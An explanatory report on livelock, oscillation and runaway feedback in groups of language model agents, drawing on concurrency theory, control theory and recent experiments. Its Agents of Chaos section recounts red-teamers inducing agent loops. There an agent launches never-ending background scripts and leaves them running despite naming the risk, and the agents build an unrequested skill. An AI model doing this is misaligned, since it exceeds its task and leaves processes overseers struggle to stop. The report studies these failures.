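# Livelock, oscillation and runaway feedback among interacting language model agents

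## What do livelock, oscillation and runaway feedback mean for language model agents?

Livelock, oscillation and runaway feedback are failures of systems whose parts respond to one another. In a livelock, every part keeps working but the system makes no progress. In an oscillation, some quantity or decision swings back and forth instead of settling. In runaway feedback, an effect strengthens its own cause and grows until a limit stops it. Computer scientists have studied livelock since the 1970s, in operating systems, databases and networks. Control engineers have dealt with the other two for longer, in steam engines and amplifiers. All three now also matter for language models, because developers run many models at once on the same task.

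### Agents and the things they share

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. An agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model writes a command, known as a tool call, such as one to read a file or run a test. The software carries out the command, adds the result to the model's input and runs the model again to get the next command. The loop ends when the model writes that the task is complete or when it reaches a limit on time or money.

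Several agents can work on a large task at the same time. *CoAgent* (2026), a paper on coordinating such groups, lists Claude Code, Codex and Cursor among the products that run agents in parallel, and Kimi Agent Swarm as one that coordinates up to a hundred agents on a single task.

Shared state is anything one agent can change and another reads. In *Position*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) distinguish shared from private state by who can write to it. An agent's own context, the text it has accumulated so far, is private because no other agent can alter it directly. A file system is shared, and so is an agent's mailbox, because other agents put messages into it. Two agents that never open the same file therefore still share state if they write to each other.

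Files, messages, controlled quantities and servers are the four kinds of shared state that come up throughout this subject. A controlled quantity is a number that several agents try to bring to a target, such as a price, a stock level or a count of running machines. A server counts as shared state because every agent changes its queue and its cache (its store of recent results) by sending requests.

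Problems with shared state are common enough to appear in bug reports. *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes agents that read different versions of the same state, and updates that are lost when the software merges several agents' work. *CoAgent* cites an audit of more than 200 recorded runs that traced over a third of all failures to misalignment between agents. That category is broad and includes agents that used the same resource without knowing about each other, so the figure is not a rate of livelock.

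### Two agents and one configuration file

Suppose two coding agents, A and B, work on one project, and both can edit a file called config.yaml, which holds settings such as addresses and port numbers. Yang and colleagues use such a file to illustrate a simple accident. Agent A reads the file and starts writing code that relies on the addresses in it. Agent B changes those addresses while A is working, so A's code is already wrong when A finishes it. Database engineers call this a stale read. Unlike the failures described below, which continue, a stale read does damage only once.

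**Deadlock.** A holds a lock on config.yaml, which keeps everyone else from writing to it, and is waiting for the test server. B holds the test server and is waiting for config.yaml. Neither can act. Müller (2025), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots*, restates the four conditions that Coffman and colleagues laid down for this in 1971:

- each party has exclusive control of what it holds;
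- it keeps hold while it waits for more;
- nobody can take a resource away by force;
- the waiting forms a circle.

All four are necessary, so removing any one of them rules the deadlock out.

**Livelock.** Without the lock, both agents can edit the file. A's tests need port 8080 and B's need port 9090. A sets the port to 8080 and its tests pass. B's tests then fail, so B traces the cause to the file and sets the port to 9090. This makes A's tests fail again, and A changes the port back. Both agents stay active and each edit repairs a real fault, but the two sets of tests never pass at the same time. Oracle's Java tutorials compare livelock to two people in a corridor who keep stepping aside in the same direction. Both can move, but they are too busy responding to each other to get past.

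**Oscillation.** The port number in that example alternates between 8080 and 9090, so the livelock is also an oscillation. Müller counts every oscillation that blocks progress as a livelock, but points out that livelocked robots may make one avoiding manoeuvre after another without ever returning to an earlier position. Agents editing a file could do the same if A moved the port setting to a new section, B renamed the section, A added an override and B removed what it overrides. No version of the file would recur, so a check for repeated states would miss the livelock. An oscillation is not a livelock if work still gets done. For example, a pool that keeps jumping between four and twelve machines wastes money, but its jobs may still finish.

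In **starvation**, one agent makes no progress while the group as a whole does. For example, agents A and B edit the same file, and the software rejects any edit that starts from an outdated copy. B's edits take seconds, but A needs three minutes for each of its own. Whenever A is ready, B has changed the file again, so A has to start over while B keeps completing tasks.

**Runaway feedback.** A adds a comment to the file to justify a setting. B answers with two comments, and A answers each of those with two more. The number of new comments doubles at every pass until the file no longer fits in either model's context window.

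Ho, Smith and Hand (2005), in *On Deadlock, Livelock, and Forward Progress*, complained that the literature had used "livelock" for starvation, endless execution and almost any failure to make progress. One of their examples of endless execution is a single process looping through a corrupted list. A narrower sense is more useful here, in which a livelock requires at least two agents, each acting in response to the other. A lone agent that keeps rerunning the same failing command is stuck, but it has no other agent to coordinate with, so its behavior is weak evidence about how groups behave.

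### Why every single step can look correct

*Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977) divided the properties one might want to prove about a program into safety properties, which state that something will not happen, and liveness properties, which state that something must happen. *Proving Liveness Properties of Concurrent Programs* (Owicki and Lamport, 1982) rephrased these as something bad never happening and something good eventually happening. For example, "Two agents never write to the file at the same moment" is a safety property, and "Every request eventually gets an answer" is a liveness property.

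Owicki and Lamport list the absence of deadlock under safety and the absence of livelock under liveness. Usage varies, and lecturers at the University of Cambridge teach both under liveness, but the split makes sense because a deadlock is a state from which no further step is possible, while the fault in a livelock lies in the sequence of steps. At every moment in the dispute over the port, the file is valid, no agent has broken a rule, and whichever agent is acting has a sound reason to act. A reviewer who checks each edit for correct syntax, and for whether it fixes the test it was meant to fix, will therefore approve all of them.

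This makes livelock hard to establish. Lamport explains in his tutorial *Safety versus Liveness* that one has to look at the entire behaviour to know whether a liveness property failed. Taken strictly, this means no finite log can prove a livelock, since the ninety-first change of port might be the last. Ho and colleagues therefore advise against defining livelock by the liveness property. They instead set a deadline, such as a response to every request within ten seconds, and declare the system at a standstill when the deadline passes. A monitor can check this, but someone has to choose the deadline, and a group of agents that is merely slow will also be declared at a standstill.

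Someone also has to define progress. Ho and colleagues treat forward progress as specific to each application and as requiring detailed knowledge of what the program is for. A progress measure is a number computed from the shared state that must improve if the group is getting closer to finishing. For A and B, it might be the number of tests that pass across the whole project. During their conflict, the number of edits rises steadily while the number of passing tests does not improve, and this difference is about the most direct evidence of livelock one can get.

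Guaranteeing each agent a turn does not resolve the conflict over the port. Owicki and Lamport define fairness as a guarantee that every process gets a chance to make progress, whatever the others do, and many programs meet their liveness requirements only under that guarantee. The conflict is already fair in this sense, since A and B both get turns, but each uses its turn to undo the other's work.

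### Feedback, gain, delay and damping

Control engineers also study this kind of problem. In *Feedback Systems*, Åström and Murray (2006) define feedback as a situation in which two or more changing systems are connected so that each influences the other. They give the steam engine governor as an early engineering example. When the engine speeds up, a pair of spinning weights swings outward and a linkage closes the throttle, which slows the engine down. Reasoning about which part causes which is circular, so one has to analyse the loop as a whole. They warn that badly applied feedback can cause oscillations or even runaway behaviour.

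To a first approximation, the outcome depends on the loop gain, which is the ratio of a disturbance after one trip round the loop to the disturbance before it. The disturbance shrinks when the size of the gain is below one and grows when it is above one. With a gain of 0.5, an error of 8 units goes 8, 4, 2, 1 over successive rounds. With a gain of 1.5, it goes 8, 12, 18, 27, which is runaway feedback. If each response overshoots the target, the gain is negative and the error changes sign every round. A gain of −0.5 gives 8, −4, 2, −1, a swing that fades, while −1.5 gives 8, −12, 18, −27, a swing that grows. A gain of exactly −1 gives 8, −8, 8, −8, a swing that continues forever at the same size. In the exchange of comments above, the gain was two because every comment drew two replies.

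The rule is exact when a disturbance goes around the loop in separate rounds and each round multiplies it by the same number. For continuous systems, Åström and Murray call it essentially true, with subtleties. Engineers can stabilize some loops by raising the gain, and designers of feedback amplifiers were the first to encounter such loops. Real disturbances also stop growing eventually, for example when a budget runs out or a server stops responding.

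Delay is the time between a change and the return of its effect, and it can turn a correction into a push in the wrong direction. In one of Åström and Murray's worked examples, a controller regulates a temperature through a material that conducts heat slowly. Fast fluctuations arrive late and weakened. At one frequency they arrive exactly half a cycle late, so the controller adds heat when it is no longer needed. About 4.3% of the fluctuation gets through at that frequency, so the controller can multiply the error by up to about 23 (one divided by 0.0432) before the gain around the loop reaches one. Above that, the swings grow. A response that is safe in a loop with little delay can therefore be too strong in one with a long delay.

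Damping is any change that makes swings shrink from one round to the next, as shock absorbers do in a car. For an agent, it could be an instruction to make only half of the correction that seems necessary, or to wait until the last change has shown its effect. Groups need damping more than single agents do, because several agents that each correct the whole of the same error will together overcorrect. Servers can also enter a runaway loop called a retry storm, in which clients retry failed requests and the added load causes more failures. When the overload outlasts the event that set it off, engineers call it a metastable failure.

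### What separates these agents from older processes and controllers

The classical results concern programs and machines that act quickly and do exactly what their designers specified. Language model agents differ from these programs and machines in four ways.

*Language model agents act slowly.* According to Yang and colleagues, a model's inference, in which it produces its next output, takes seconds to minutes, compared with milliseconds for a simple tool call and microseconds for a database transaction. Other agents can change the shared state several times while one agent is choosing its next step, so what that agent read is often out of date by the time it acts. For a group of agents, what database engineers call a stale read and what control engineers call delay are the same problem. *S-Bus* (2026) describes a typical outcome, in which two agents read the same shared text, each prepares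 a valid change, and one change silently overwrites the other.

Faster models would help with this problem, because they shorten the time in which the state can change. Yang and colleagues argue in a position paper that more capable models would not help, because the chance of some conflict approaches certainty as a group of agents grows, however good the model is. Their argument applies only where agents write to the same things, and they grant that agents with separate inputs run a lower risk.

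*Copies of one model choose alike.* Developers often run several agents on the same model, and copies with the same instructions and the same view of the problem tend to choose the same option. Müller's dissertation opens with a passage from al-Ghazālī, written around 1095, about a thirsty man who faces two identical glasses of water and cannot take either unless one seems prettier, lighter or nearer to his right hand. The two people blocking each other in the corridor also need a difference, but between themselves rather than between their options. Symmetry breaking means making identical agents act differently, by chance, rank or order, so that they stop colliding.

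*DPBench* (2026) tests agents on a classic puzzle of this kind, the dining philosophers. Philosophers sit round a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs two forks to eat. If they all pick up the fork on their left at once, each holds one fork and waits forever for another. Groups of Gemini 2.5 Flash agents deadlocked 90% of the time when they acted simultaneously. The rate fell to zero after the experimenters added a paragraph to the instructions fixing the order in which to take forks. Four of the six agents tested never deadlocked when acting one at a time. This fits the idea that similarity between agents is part of the problem, but it doesn't isolate the effect of similarity, since a mixed group could also deadlock if its members all grabbed forks at once.

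*They follow instructions most of the time.* A prompt can tell agents to check for other edits before writing, but nothing enforces that instruction the way an operating system enforces a lock. Yang and colleagues call the guarantees that prompts provide limited and brittle. If agents obey a rule 99 times in 100 at each step, ten agents taking fifty steps each will break it about five times. Unreliability can also help. Two perfectly consistent walkers could block each other in that corridor forever, but if they occasionally stumble, they will eventually get past each other. Copies of a model can be unreliable in this way and still behave alike, because they can share a favourite choice and sometimes depart from it.

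*Their messages are free text.* In a classical protocol, messages come in a fixed set of types, so the receiver can tell a request from an acknowledgement. An agent may instead receive "Looks good, I'll keep an eye on it", which could be an approval, a promise of more work or a goodbye. Free text also makes progress hard to measure. Earlier drafts of *S-Bus* defined a harmful collision as one that leaves the shared text off every valid path to the goal. Reviewers objected that there is no agreed way to define a valid path when the state is ordinary language, and the final version uses a purely structural definition that a program can check. *CoAgent*, by contrast, argues that language models can help resolve conflicts, because a model can understand what two conflicting edits were for and a lock manager cannot. The paper proposes to build its remedies on that understanding.

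## Does text passed repeatedly through language models settle, cycle or drift?

In the simplest feedback loop involving a language model, a program takes the model's output and gives it back to the same model, or to a different one, as the next input. The loop has no tools, files or task to finish. Experimenters can run thousands of these loops cheaply. They can also change one thing at a time, which is hard to do with agents working on a real codebase.

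### Fixed points, cycles and chaos

A dynamical system consists of a state and a rule that turns each state into the next. Here the state is a text and the rule is a call to the model, but numbers make easier examples. Under the rule "halve it and add 3", the number 10 becomes 8, then 7, then 6.5, and so on towards 6. The rule leaves 6 unchanged, so 6 is a fixed point. Under the rule "subtract it from 10", 3 becomes 7 and 7 becomes 3 again, which is a cycle of period two.

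An attractor is a state, or a set of states, that nearby starting points move towards. The 6 in the first example is an attractor, but the pair 3 and 7 is not, because a sequence starting at 4 alternates between 4 and 6 and never gets closer to that pair. A limit cycle is a cycle that nearby states move towards. An attractor's basin is the set of starting points that lead to it.

The rule x → 4x(1 − x) is chaotic. It keeps any number between 0 and 1 inside that range, but the sequence almost never settles or repeats. If two sequences start at 0.3 and 0.300001, the gap between them doubles per step on average, and after about twenty steps they are effectively unrelated. The loop gain for small differences therefore averages two, even though the numbers stay bounded. The Lyapunov exponent is the logarithm of that average gain, so it is positive when small differences grow and negative when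 they shrink.

### Paraphrasing a paraphrase

*Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that when a model repeatedly paraphrases its own output, the wording tends to alternate rather than move steadily further from the original. The experiments ran 15 rounds of paraphrasing on 1,000 English sentences, 300 English paragraphs and 400 Chinese sentences, using eight models from the Mistral, Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and GPT-4o families. In one example, the filibuster "serves as a safeguard" in round 7, "acts as a protection" in round 8, and "serves as a safeguard" again in round 9.

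The periodicity score measures how closely each version of a text matches the version two rounds earlier. It is one minus the average distance between the two, where distance is the number of single-character edits needed to turn one into the other, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. On English sentences, the score was 0.60 for Llama 3 70B, 0.81 for GPT-4o and 0.86 for Qwen2.5-7B. For comparison, a direct paraphrase has a distance of about 0.68, which would correspond to a score of roughly 0.3.

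A text that stopped changing would also score a perfect 1, so the score alone can't establish alternation. The evidence for alternation comes from the distances between all pairs of rounds, which show that odd-numbered versions resemble one another, as do even-numbered ones, but the two groups differ.

Other rewriting tasks gave similar results on paragraphs. Polishing scored 0.86, simplifying 0.83, translating between English and Chinese 0.87, and switching between formal and informal style 0.65, compared with 0.80 for paraphrasing. The translation and style results are weaker evidence because the instruction alternates in both tasks. For example, a loop from English to Chinese and back cannot have a period of one.

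Wang and colleagues attribute the cycle to invertibility. If B is a paraphrase of A, then A is also a paraphrase of B, so returning to the earlier wording is always a legitimate answer. Over the rounds, the models' outputs became more predictable from their inputs, and the inputs became almost as predictable from the outputs. Suppose a model gives one wording the highest probability and another the second highest. If it is told to change whichever one it receives, it will alternate between them. Wang and colleagues leave open why the inputs become so predictable from the outputs.

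They also tried to break the cycle. (Temperature, in the table, is a setting that controls how much chance enters the choice of each word.)

| Change to the loop | Result |
|---|---|
| Random choice among four prompts each round | Cycle persists |
| Four different models in alternation | Cycle persists |
| Temperature of up to 1.5, from 0.6 | Cycle persists; nonsense at still higher values |
| Prompt demanding varied words and syntax | Score falls from 0.80 to 0.67 |
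| Synonyms for 5% of the text | Score falls from 0.77 to 0.73 |
| Random insertions or deletions in 5% of the text | Score falls from 0.77 to 0.66 |
| Word swaps in 5% of the text | Score falls from 0.77 to 0.62 |
| Previous version also in the prompt | Period of three |
| Least predictable of several candidates | Weaker cycle, but the meaning drifts |
| Random choice among several candidates | Weaker cycle, with little loss of meaning |

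The period of three is the best support for the explanation. If each new version has to differ from the last two, the most recent version it can repeat is the one from three rounds back. The last row points to a weakness in the set-up. The standard runs kept the most probable of ten candidates each time, which itself favours the same few wordings.

The second row matters most for groups. Handing the text to a different model each round did not work as a form of symmetry breaking, apparently because the models give high probability to much the same phrasings. The dispute over the port number is similar because an edit that undoes the last one is always available and always looks reasonable.

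The behaviour also depends on the instruction. *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* (2026) describes text that a model is repeatedly told to improve as settling into a "soft fixed-point region", a group of similar versions, because exact repetition is too strict a test for prose. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026), a paper on evolving programs with language models, cites an earlier study of repeated refactoring in which the code alternated between a few variants under some prompts. *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models* (Tacheny, 2025) classifies loops as contractive, oscillatory or exploratory and finds that changing only the prompt can move a model between these behaviours.

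### How much text it takes to move a loop

Conversations between two models also seem to settle into typical patterns. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, ran 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics. Debates between two copies of one model started out alike and moved towards a region typical of that model, and reruns from three random seeds reached comparable regions. In mixed pairs, some models influenced their partners more than others did. Partners of Claude Haiku 4.5 picked up its habit of commenting on the conversation, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced by its partners.

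Ko and Geiping's measure of whether two models end in separate regions deserves less weight. It divides the average squared distance between the two models' endpoints by the spread of one model's own endpoints, and they take a result above one as a sign of separate regions. But that average already includes the spread, so the result can never be below one, and two identical models would get about two. The eight scores run from 1.50 to 4.08.

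A better test of an attractor is to push the text away from it and see whether the text returns. Kaplanski (2026), in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, did this with 30-step loops on GPT-4o mini, injecting 5 to 400 tokens (words or parts of words) in the main runs. The loops differed in how they built the next input. An append loop adds each output to a growing transcript, a replace loop keeps only the latest output, and a third kind uses a dialogue format.

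In the append loops, after an injection of about 40 tokens, or two sentences, half the runs ended in a different cluster of texts from a matching undisturbed run. Two undisturbed runs also ended in different clusters 35% of the time because of random sampling. The rate for disturbed runs levelled off at 67%, so the injection accounted for at most about 32 percentage points.

Whether the change lasted depended on memory. When the loop kept only the most recent 12,000 characters, injecting 400 tokens moved the text out of its original cluster and kept it out through step 30 in about 36% of runs. The injected text usually dropped out of the window before the end. When the loop kept the whole history, the figure passed 50% at around 400 tokens and reached 75–80% by 1,500. Keeping the text in the specific cluster the injection had moved it to took more injected text, roughly 1,000 to 2,000 tokens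 for half the runs. Limited memory therefore acts as a kind of damping here, though it would discard a useful correction as readily as a harmful disturbance.

Replace loops seemed to switch almost every time, but this was mostly because the injected text overwrote the state. When Kaplanski showed the model the injected text without making it the next state, switching fell to 12–32%.

In *What Iterated Self-Feeding Probes of Language Models Measure*, Vera Zúñiga (2026) built a ring of tokens and had a program repeatedly redraw each one from a language model's probabilities, given its neighbours. Below a certain temperature, the ring froze. Zúñiga measured this transition to three decimal places and for four months mistook it for a property of language models. In the frozen state, 81 of 96 positions held a line break. Adding one beginning-of-text marker to the input cut the most common token's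 share from 74.4% to 24.1% in the same model. Zúñiga recommends changing the model and the loop separately, holding the other fixed each time, to see which change affects the result.

By that test, the two-step cycle in repeated paraphrasing comes largely from the loop. It persists when the model is changed, and it becomes a three-step cycle when the prompt includes one more version of the text. This helps people who design groups of agents, because they control the loop.

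Findings from paraphrasing loops carry over only in part to agents with tools, because nothing new enters a paraphrasing loop after the first text. An agent that runs a test receives a result that doesn't depend on which phrasing the model is most likely to produce. That result can end a cycle that rewording alone would continue. It can also prolong a cycle, as in the port dispute, where test failures prompt each reversal. Paraphrasing loops show that models can cycle without any conflict of goals, but not how often working agents do so.

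### Chaos in a loop without words

In *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, Jones (2026) found chaos in a loop even further from everyday use. Normally a model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software picks one. Instead of picking a token, Jones fed back the probability-weighted average of all the tokens' embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model. Some recent reasoning methods do something similar. Because the prompt stayed fixed and the model saw only the latest average, each step applied the same smooth function to a list of numbers, so the mathematics of dynamical systems applies directly.

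Jones varied the temperature and a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers added to the model's internal state, in models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Some settings produced repeating text, such as "is it is it", and others produced chaos. In the main map of Qwen2.5-0.5B, 30% of the settings met the criterion for chaos, and 74% of a random sample of those were still chaotic after 100,000 steps. A computer-assisted proof shows that one setting has two attracting cycles, one of period two and one of period three, so the text depends on where the loop starts.

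A bifurcation is a change in the kind of long-run behaviour as a setting passes a critical value. Jones followed a cycle of period three as its period doubled to 6, 12, 24 and beyond on the way to chaos. The gaps between successive doublings shrank by a factor that approached 4.669, Feigenbaum's constant, which also appears in simple rules like the one for x above.

The gain of this loop is the inverse of the temperature, times the spread of the competing tokens' embeddings, times the network's sensitivity to its input. At very high temperatures, the inverse temperature is tiny and differences die out. At very low temperatures, a single token usually has nearly all the probability, which leaves little spread to amplify. Jones found chaos at temperatures in between, where several tokens compete.

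The chaotic loops were also hard to reproduce. Servers process requests in batches, and the composition of a batch affects tiny rounding errors. Changing only the batch layout altered the text of 173 of 192 chaotic loops but 7 of 192 periodic ones.

Jones then coupled two copies of the loop. After each step, each copy received a mixture of the two outputs, weighted c for the other copy's and 1 − c for its own. If a single loop has Lyapunov exponent λ, a small difference between the copies grows by a factor of e^λ per step on average, and the mixing multiplies it by 1 − 2c. The copies should therefore converge once c exceeds ½(1 − e^−λ). For the most chaotic of three settings, λ was 0.437, so differences grew about 1.55-fold per step and the predicted threshold was 0.177.

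The measured growth rates were within 0.051 per step of the prediction, but the locking thresholds matched theory less consistently. The least chaotic pair locked near its predicted threshold of 0.046, while another needed a share of 0.12 to 0.16 instead of the predicted 0.089. At shares somewhat above 0.089, that second pair agreed to about 14 decimal places and then diverged sharply, 5 to 10 times in 10,000 steps. Many weakly coupled pairs stopped being chaotic and settled into a joint cycle in which the two copies wrote different or staggered texts.

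Agents that exchange text are a different system, because choosing a token either erases a small difference or turns it into a different word, and because an agent's context grows. Jones does not claim that ordinary sampled text is chaotic in this sense, and tests on ordinary sampled answers found no drop in accuracy tied to chaos in the corresponding loop. The coupled copies do show that more contact between two unstable loops does not necessarily lead to steady agreement.

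### Talking before acting, and who talks to whom

Models playing a game come closer to making decisions than models passing text along. In *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking*, Lore and Heydari (2026) had pairs of small models (7 to 9 billion parameters) play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. In half of the conditions, the players exchanged a non-binding sentence before every move. They averaged each round's cooperation rate over 100 games, fitted a smooth curve to the ten averages, and measured how far the averages were from the curve.

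Exchanging messages made the cooperation curve steadier in 20 of 24 combinations of model and framing, and the effect was significant in 17 of them. For Qwen2.5-7B in a business framing, the typical deviation fell from 0.41 to 0.005. At temperature zero and without messages, Qwen and Granite deviated by 0.52 in nearly every framing. A population that switched between full cooperation and full defection every round would score about 0.5, so these players were probably switching together, and messages mostly stopped this.

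Messages made two other models less steady. At zero temperature, Falcon 3 and Gemma 2 were perfectly steady without messages, but under a "social" framing messages raised Falcon's deviation from 0 to 0.43 and Gemma's to 0.05. In random networks of 50 agents, Qwen and Gemma were less steady with one-word messages than with none, though the differences were only one or two hundredths. Lore and Heydari suggest that a single word adds noise without enough context to interpret it. Their measure covers only steadiness, so a pair that always defects counts as perfectly steady.

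An experiment with more than two agents needs a rule for which agents interact. *Graph Feedback Controls Consensus and Clique Formation in Open-Weight Language-Model Populations* (Saab and Abdallah, 2026) studies this with a naming game. Over 200 rounds, ten agents each pick one of ten meaningless labels, see what their partner picked, and try to match. No label is better than another, so agreement can come only from interaction.

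Without memory of past partners' choices, none of 45 populations made up of a single model ended in agreement. In a mixed population with memory, agents agreed in the final round in 21 of 126 runs when they were paired by similar preferences, in 31 when partners were shuffled among the same participants, and in 78 when meetings were also spread evenly over all agents. Pairing by similarity kept emerging groups apart, and each group went on confirming its own label.

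Contact between agents did not always lead to agreement. In one mixed population, agents running the Yi model met agents running other models about a thousand times in each of several set-ups, but adopted the other agent's label in at most 3% of those encounters. Yi agents agreed with each other almost every time.

Agreement did not always last. Under pairing rules other than similarity, populations of Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B reached agreement in all 72 runs of each model. All of the 14B populations later lost it, compared with three of the 32B populations. This may be partly because the smaller model gives too much weight to the most recent record. When two records favoured one label and the most recent favoured another, the 14B model ranked the most recent label first 91.6% of the time, compared with 25.0% for the 32B model. A program that stopped checking at the first agreement would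 have counted all 72 of the 14B runs as successes.

Saab and Abdallah also replaced the labels with answers to 100 difficult exam questions. Six agents paired at random all settled on the right answer in 13.8% of runs and all on the same wrong answer in 27.8%. Pairing agents by similarity lowered these figures to 8.0% and 18.0%, but the share of final answers that were correct barely changed, at about a third.

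## Why do agents' conversations and hand-offs fail to end, and how often?

The paraphrasing loops and naming games ended because the experimenters' software stopped them after a set number of rounds. Agents working in a group often have to decide for themselves whether a conversation is over or a task is theirs to finish, and their software may run them again whenever a new message arrives.

### Two agents that answer each other's answers

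Suppose agent A sends agent B a finished report. B's software adds the message to B's context and runs the model, which writes a short thank-you note. Delivering the note to A triggers A's model, which replies that it was glad to help and offers to do more, and that reply triggers B again. The work was finished when A sent the report, and every message since has been ordinary politeness. The exchange continues because an agent in this set-up cannot receive a message without replying, so even a goodbye triggers another reply.

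If every message has the same chance r of drawing a reply, a conversation lasts 1/(1 − r) messages on average. That is 10 messages when r is 0.9 and 100 when r is 0.99. If both agents have instructions to always reply, the conversation never ends. The cost of running the agents rises faster than the number of messages, because the model rereads the conversation before each reply. In a thread of 100 messages of 200 tokens each, the agents write 20,000 tokens but read almost a million.

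In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs had an agent named Claudius run a small office shop. In the project's second phase, they gave it a manager, an agent named Seymour Cash. Both ran on the same Claude model and talked in a Slack channel. Staff sometimes woke up to find that the two had chatted all night and drifted into talk of "eternal transcendence". In the excerpt Anthropic published, Cash announces an "ultimate final achievement" and Claudius answers with an "ultimate final confirmation".

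The agents themselves wrote the figure of 12 hours 47 minutes in the excerpt, in a boast about sales. Anthropic doesn't report a measured length or cost for the chats. The shop kept trading and its results improved during this phase, so the business as a whole was not in a livelock. More aggressive prompting eventually curbed the night-time chats.

Anthropic links these chats to a "spiritual bliss attractor state" it had described for Claude 4, which fits Ko and Geiping's finding that two copies of one model drift towards a region typical of that model. An attractor can explain what the agents talked about, but not why they were still talking at dawn. The chats could last that long only because each message set the other agent running and nothing else stopped them.

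### Six agents with real email and chat

Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, tried to cause such loops. They gave six agents their own machines, email accounts and access to the chat service Discord. Twenty researchers then spent two weeks in February 2026 trying to make the agents fail. Four of the agents ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6.

The work on loops began with a false alarm. Two agents were replying back and forth, and their owner panicked and took one of them down. It later turned out that a person had been stepping in every few messages to get the agents to write more. A long exchange is therefore weak evidence of a loop between agents until someone has checked what prompted each message.

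The researchers then made four attempts through Discord. First, they asked an agent named Ash to keep checking its files until nothing had changed. Ash checked at growing intervals for about three minutes, declared the files stable and stopped. Next, they asked it to write the time of its last check into a file and to monitor that same file, so that each check would change what it was checking. Instead of looping itself, Ash wrote two background scripts with no end condition, one to update the file and one to monitor it, and reported that the setup was complete.

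In the third attempt, Ash contacted another agent, Flux, to compare notes. Flux mistook its own earlier messages for those of a second copy of itself and began posting its source code to compare with the supposed copy. Ash diagnosed the mistake correctly but did not intervene. After about six minutes, Flux worked out what was happening and ended the conversation.

Only the fourth attempt produced a long loop. In that attempt, a researcher who owned neither agent told both to respond to each other's messages with their thoughts and a follow-up question. That instruction sets r to one, so the result shows that agents will loop when told to, even by someone who isn't their owner. It does not show that they fall into loops unprompted.

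Two versions of the work differ on how long this loop lasted. The paper reports that it ran for at least nine days, used about 60,000 tokens, and ended when the owner stopped it. The version on the project's website, which appears to be later, reports that it ran for about one hour on 8 February and that the agents ended it themselves. It omits the token count. Neither version explains the change. The token count fits an hour better than nine days, over which it would average only about 5,000 words a day. Whichever duration is correct, 60,000 tokens would cost only 60 cents at $10 per million tokens.

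The same instruction might also keep the relay going for longer than an hour today. The agents relied on scheduled jobs to continue it, and such jobs often failed to run until a software upgrade two days later.

During the relay, the two agents designed a coordination protocol and wrote it up as a reusable skill, which nobody had asked for. The relay instruction didn't specify how to measure progress, so whether this work counts as progress depends on the measure chosen.

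The background processes seem more worrying than the conversation. Ash had two scripts running, and Flux set up a scheduled job to check indefinitely for new messages from Ash. When asked what would happen with ten monitored files, Ash listed wasted resources and processes that would be hard to stop later, but it left its scripts running and offered to build a version that could handle more files. Monitoring only the chat would have shown a short, finished conversation.

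In another episode, Ash said more than a dozen times during an argument with a researcher that it was done responding, but answered again each time someone new addressed it. Shapira and colleagues point out that Ash had no way to filter messages or halt its own processing, so even a perfectly calibrated agent would have failed. The same software does let agents stay silent during scheduled checks for work. It runs each agent every 30 minutes, and an agent with nothing to do writes a fixed code that the software discards, so the reply doesn't trigger another agent.

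### A task that nobody keeps

In a hand-off, one agent transfers a task to another. Suppose a company runs three support agents, for refunds, technical faults and customer accounts. A customer reports that the app crashed during a payment and charged them twice.

1. The refunds agent has instructions to send anything involving a crash to the technical agent.
2. The technical agent finds that the app now works. What remains is a duplicate entry in the customer's records, so it sends the task to the accounts agent.
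3. The accounts agent sees that the customer is owed money and sends the task to the refunds agent, with a summary that mentions the crash.

The task is back where it started, even though each agent has followed a sensible rule. Each agent decides from its own instructions and the latest summary, so none has the information that would end the loop, namely that the task has been here before. If the refunds agent keeps no record of earlier tasks, it treats the task as a new request and sends it on again.

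Some inconsistency would help the agents break out of the loop, as it helps the two people who keep blocking each other in the corridor. If each agent that receives the task has a one-in-ten chance of ignoring its hand-off rule and attempting it, the task changes hands about nine times on average before an agent tries it.

This loop doesn't grow, because there is one task and one agent holding it. It would grow if agents split a task before passing it on. If the technical agent opens two tickets, one for the crash and one for the double charge, and each comes back and is split again, the number of tickets doubles each time around the loop.

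Bug reports describe several similar failures. In one from *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, tasks given to parallel agents repeated in a loop while the component meant to combine their results never ran. In another, an agent correctly signalled that the work was over, but the program kept running. One project's developers had relied on the model to write a particular word to end a conversation, and the fix was to have it call a function instead. A stop word can fail if the model paraphrases it or uses it in a sentence about something else.

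### A channel where each message draws several replies

A conversation between two agents can continue indefinitely, but it doesn't speed up, because each message draws at most one reply. In a shared channel, one message can draw several replies, and each of those can draw several more. This can be modeled as a branching process, in which each message independently produces a random number of replies.

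In a channel of five agents where everyone sees every message and each of the other four replies with probability 0.2, a message gets 4 × 0.2 = 0.8 replies on average. Those replies get 0.64 more, and the thread averages 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 messages. If the probability is 0.3, each message gets 1.2 replies on average, and the expected number of new messages grows by 20% each round, to about 6 in the tenth round and 38 in the twentieth. The average number of replies per message is the loop gain, and a thread's expected length is finite only when the loop gain is below one.

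| Chance that each agent replies | Average replies per message | Average thread length | Threads that die out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.40 | 1.7 messages | All |
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 5 messages | All |
| 0.24 | 0.96 | 25 messages | All |
| 0.30 | 1.20 | No limit | 60% |
| 0.40 | 1.60 | No limit | 23% |

The last column shows that at a reply probability of 0.3, 60% of threads still end by chance, usually early, even though the average grows without limit. A developer who tests three threads therefore has about a one-in-five chance of seeing all three end, and may wrongly conclude that the channel is safe.

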